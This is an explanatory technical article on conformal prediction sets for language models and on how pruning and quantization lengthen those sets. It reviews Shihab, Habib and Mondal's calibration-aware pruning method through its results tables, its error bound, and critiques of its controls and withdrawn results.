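The guarantee requires the labeled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Engineers must also finish compressing the model before using the labeled questions to set the threshold. If they later change the model's weights, prompt or temperature, they need a new threshold. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so coverage of 98% on one half and 82% on the other would still meet a 90% target.

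A system that may run at several precisions can use the largest threshold fitted to any of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested this approach. For a 4-bit Mistral-7B on a benchmark with up to ten options per question, a threshold fitted to the model's exact settings gave 90.6% coverage with 7.2 options per list. The largest threshold from 12 combinations of precision and temperature gave 92.7% coverage with 7.6 options per list.

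A model can meet its coverage target and still be nearly useless. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if a model's scores are random noise, its lists become random selections of options, large enough to reach the target. For 90% coverage, such lists must contain 90% of the options on average. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports lists nearly this long from the language model Jais, which contained 86% of the options in English and 89% in Arabic.

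At equal coverage, shorter lists are more useful, but a model that produces them isn't necessarily well calibrated. With two possible answers, for example, temperature scaling can make a model much better calibrated without changing any of its lists, because it keeps all the probabilities in the same order across questions.

### How pruning lengthens the lists

Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) compared pruning methods by the length of these lists in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*. One experiment used RoBERTa-base, a language model for classifying text, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories such as company, artist and village. They set a new threshold for each of the three versions so that all had about 90% coverage.

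| Version | Accuracy | Coverage | Average labels per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 90.2% | 1.43 |
| Half of weights removed by magnitude | 93.4% | 90.0% | 2.31 |
| Half removed with the new method | 94.6% | 90.1% | 1.88 |

Magnitude pruning lengthened the lists by 62%, and the new method avoided about half of that increase. Accuracy fell by about 3 points, but the usefulness of the lists fell much more.

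However, none of these models needs lists this long. A list containing only the original's top answer would be right 96.3% of the time, and even the magnitude-pruned model would exceed the 90% target with one label. Pruning lengthened the lists because it made probabilities less comparable between questions. A user could avoid the extra labels by scoring each answer by its rank instead of its probability, and conformal prediction could then guarantee the 90% target with one label.

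The original model's results also imply an odd mixture of empty and long lists. Its top answer was wrong on 3.7% of questions, but its lists missed the right answer on 9.8%. So on at least 6% of questions, the right answer ranked first but fell below the probability threshold, which left the list empty. Many other lists must have held several labels to bring the average up to 1.43.

### A pruning score based on the lists

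Shihab and colleagues try to keep the weights whose removal would most change the scores used to build the lists. Removing a weight $\theta_j$ changes a score $s$ by approximately $-\theta_j\,\partial s/\partial\theta_j$. Their measure of importance squares this change and averages it over labeled examples:

$$I_{\text{cal}}(\theta_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\theta_j\,\frac{\partial s(x_i,y_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2.$$

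Removing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 would change the score by about 0.05, while removing a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 2 would change it by about 0.4. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, but pruning by the estimated change in the score would remove the larger one first.

The full method combines the new measure with the importance score from an existing method, such as Wanda or SparseGPT:

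$$I = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{I}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tilde{I}_{\text{cal}}.$$

The tildes mean that both scores have been put on the same scale. The researchers try $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on validation questions. They keep the version with the shortest lists, provided its accuracy is within 2 points of the base method's and its coverage is at least 88%. They then use a separate set of questions to set the final threshold.

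They also prove a limit on how much pruning can lengthen the lists. Suppose it changes every score by at most $\varepsilon$. The threshold can then move by at most $\varepsilon$, so a label can enter the new list only if its original score was within $2\varepsilon$ of the old threshold. If there are $K$ labels, and $M$ is the greatest density of any label's scores in that range, then

$$\text{average increase in list length} \le 2MK\varepsilon.$$

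For example, if pruning changes every probability by a factor of at most 1.2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.18. With 14 labels and a density of 0.1, the lists can grow by at most 0.5 labels on average. If probabilities can double or halve, the limit is 1.9 labels.

The theorem applies to any pruning method, so it doesn't show that the new method keeps $\varepsilon$ small. The theorem requires a limit on the largest change for any label, but the importance measure estimates the average change for the right label, one weight at a time. Removing half of a network's weights can have effects that those separate estimates miss.

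### How much ordinary gradients explain

The importance measure is close to the one in SNIP, an older pruning method. When the score is $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the right answer, it equals the log loss used in training, so the gradients are the same. SNIP averages the absolute value of weight times gradient, while the new measure averages its square.

Shihab and colleagues tested whether ordinary gradients could produce the same improvement. They pruned half the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and used the same 14 categories. Coverage was again close to 90%.

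| Pruning method | Accuracy | Average labels per list |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 31.0% | 11.2 |
| SNIP-style gradients alone | 34.1% | 9.6 |
| Wanda with SNIP-style gradients | 35.2% | 9.2 |
| Wanda with the new measure | 29.7% | 9.0 |
| Wanda with the new measure near the threshold | 31.9% | 8.4 |

Adding SNIP-style gradients to Wanda shortened the lists by 2.0 labels, compared with 2.2 for the new measure, and gave higher accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the two methods differ in list length. They didn't run this control for RoBERTa, so ordinary gradients might explain much of the improvement there too.

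The version in the last row measures gradients for any label whose score is close to a preliminary threshold, because those labels are the most likely to enter or leave a list. It gave the shortest lists in the comparison, but accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with Wanda and SNIP-style gradients. Combining the same idea with SparseGPT shortened lists from 8.6 labels to 7.8 and left accuracy about the same, at 37%.

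The extra calculations make pruning slower but don't slow the finished model. Wanda took 7.8 minutes on one server chip, the basic version of the new method took 31.4, and the version that focuses on the threshold took 68.7. All versions of the new method also need labeled examples.

### The pruned Qwen models are too inaccurate to use

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B on five classification tasks at 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity. Adding the new measure to SparseGPT shortened the lists in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and sparsity, and raised accuracy in 11. The table gives list length at 50% sparsity, with accuracy in brackets. Banking77 and CLINC150 contain requests, and a program must match each request to one of many intents.

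| Task | Length of random lists | SparseGPT | SparseGPT with the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14, 14 labels | 12.6 | 10.1 (34.7%) | 8.6 (36.6%) |
| Banking77, 77 labels | 69.3 | 36.7 (32.7%) | 32.1 (35.1%) |
| CLINC150, 150 labels | 135 | 68.9 (29.2%) | 61.7 (32.6%) |

The lists are shorter than random ones, but a list of 32 possible intents would be of little use to a bank. An unpruned model of the same size can do far better. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments, lists from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged only about 1.2 labels on DBpedia-14 across 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions. Their prompts and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough, but pruning half the weights without retraining seems to have destroyed most of the model's ability on this task.

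Llama-3-8B kept more of its accuracy. On DBpedia-14, SparseGPT at 50% sparsity reduced accuracy from 78% to 61% and lengthened the average list from 4.5 labels to 8.9. With the new measure, accuracy was 65% and the average list had 7.2 labels. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was almost the same for both pruned versions (7.25 and 7.28), so it would not have revealed these differences.

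Some results on smaller tasks look implausible. On AG News, which has four categories, a model pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda produced lists averaging 3.86 labels with 90% coverage. Random lists would need an average of only 3.6 labels for the same coverage. The model's lists left out an average of 0.14 labels per question, and 10% of them lacked the correct label, so about 71% of the omitted labels were correct, compared with 25% if labels were omitted at random.

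Shihab and colleagues withdrew some results after an audit found that lists supposed to contain every label sometimes omitted the correct one. They also dropped a plot of expected calibration error (ECE) without replacing it with corrected values, so their final results cover the length of the lists but not the calibration of the pruned models' confidence.
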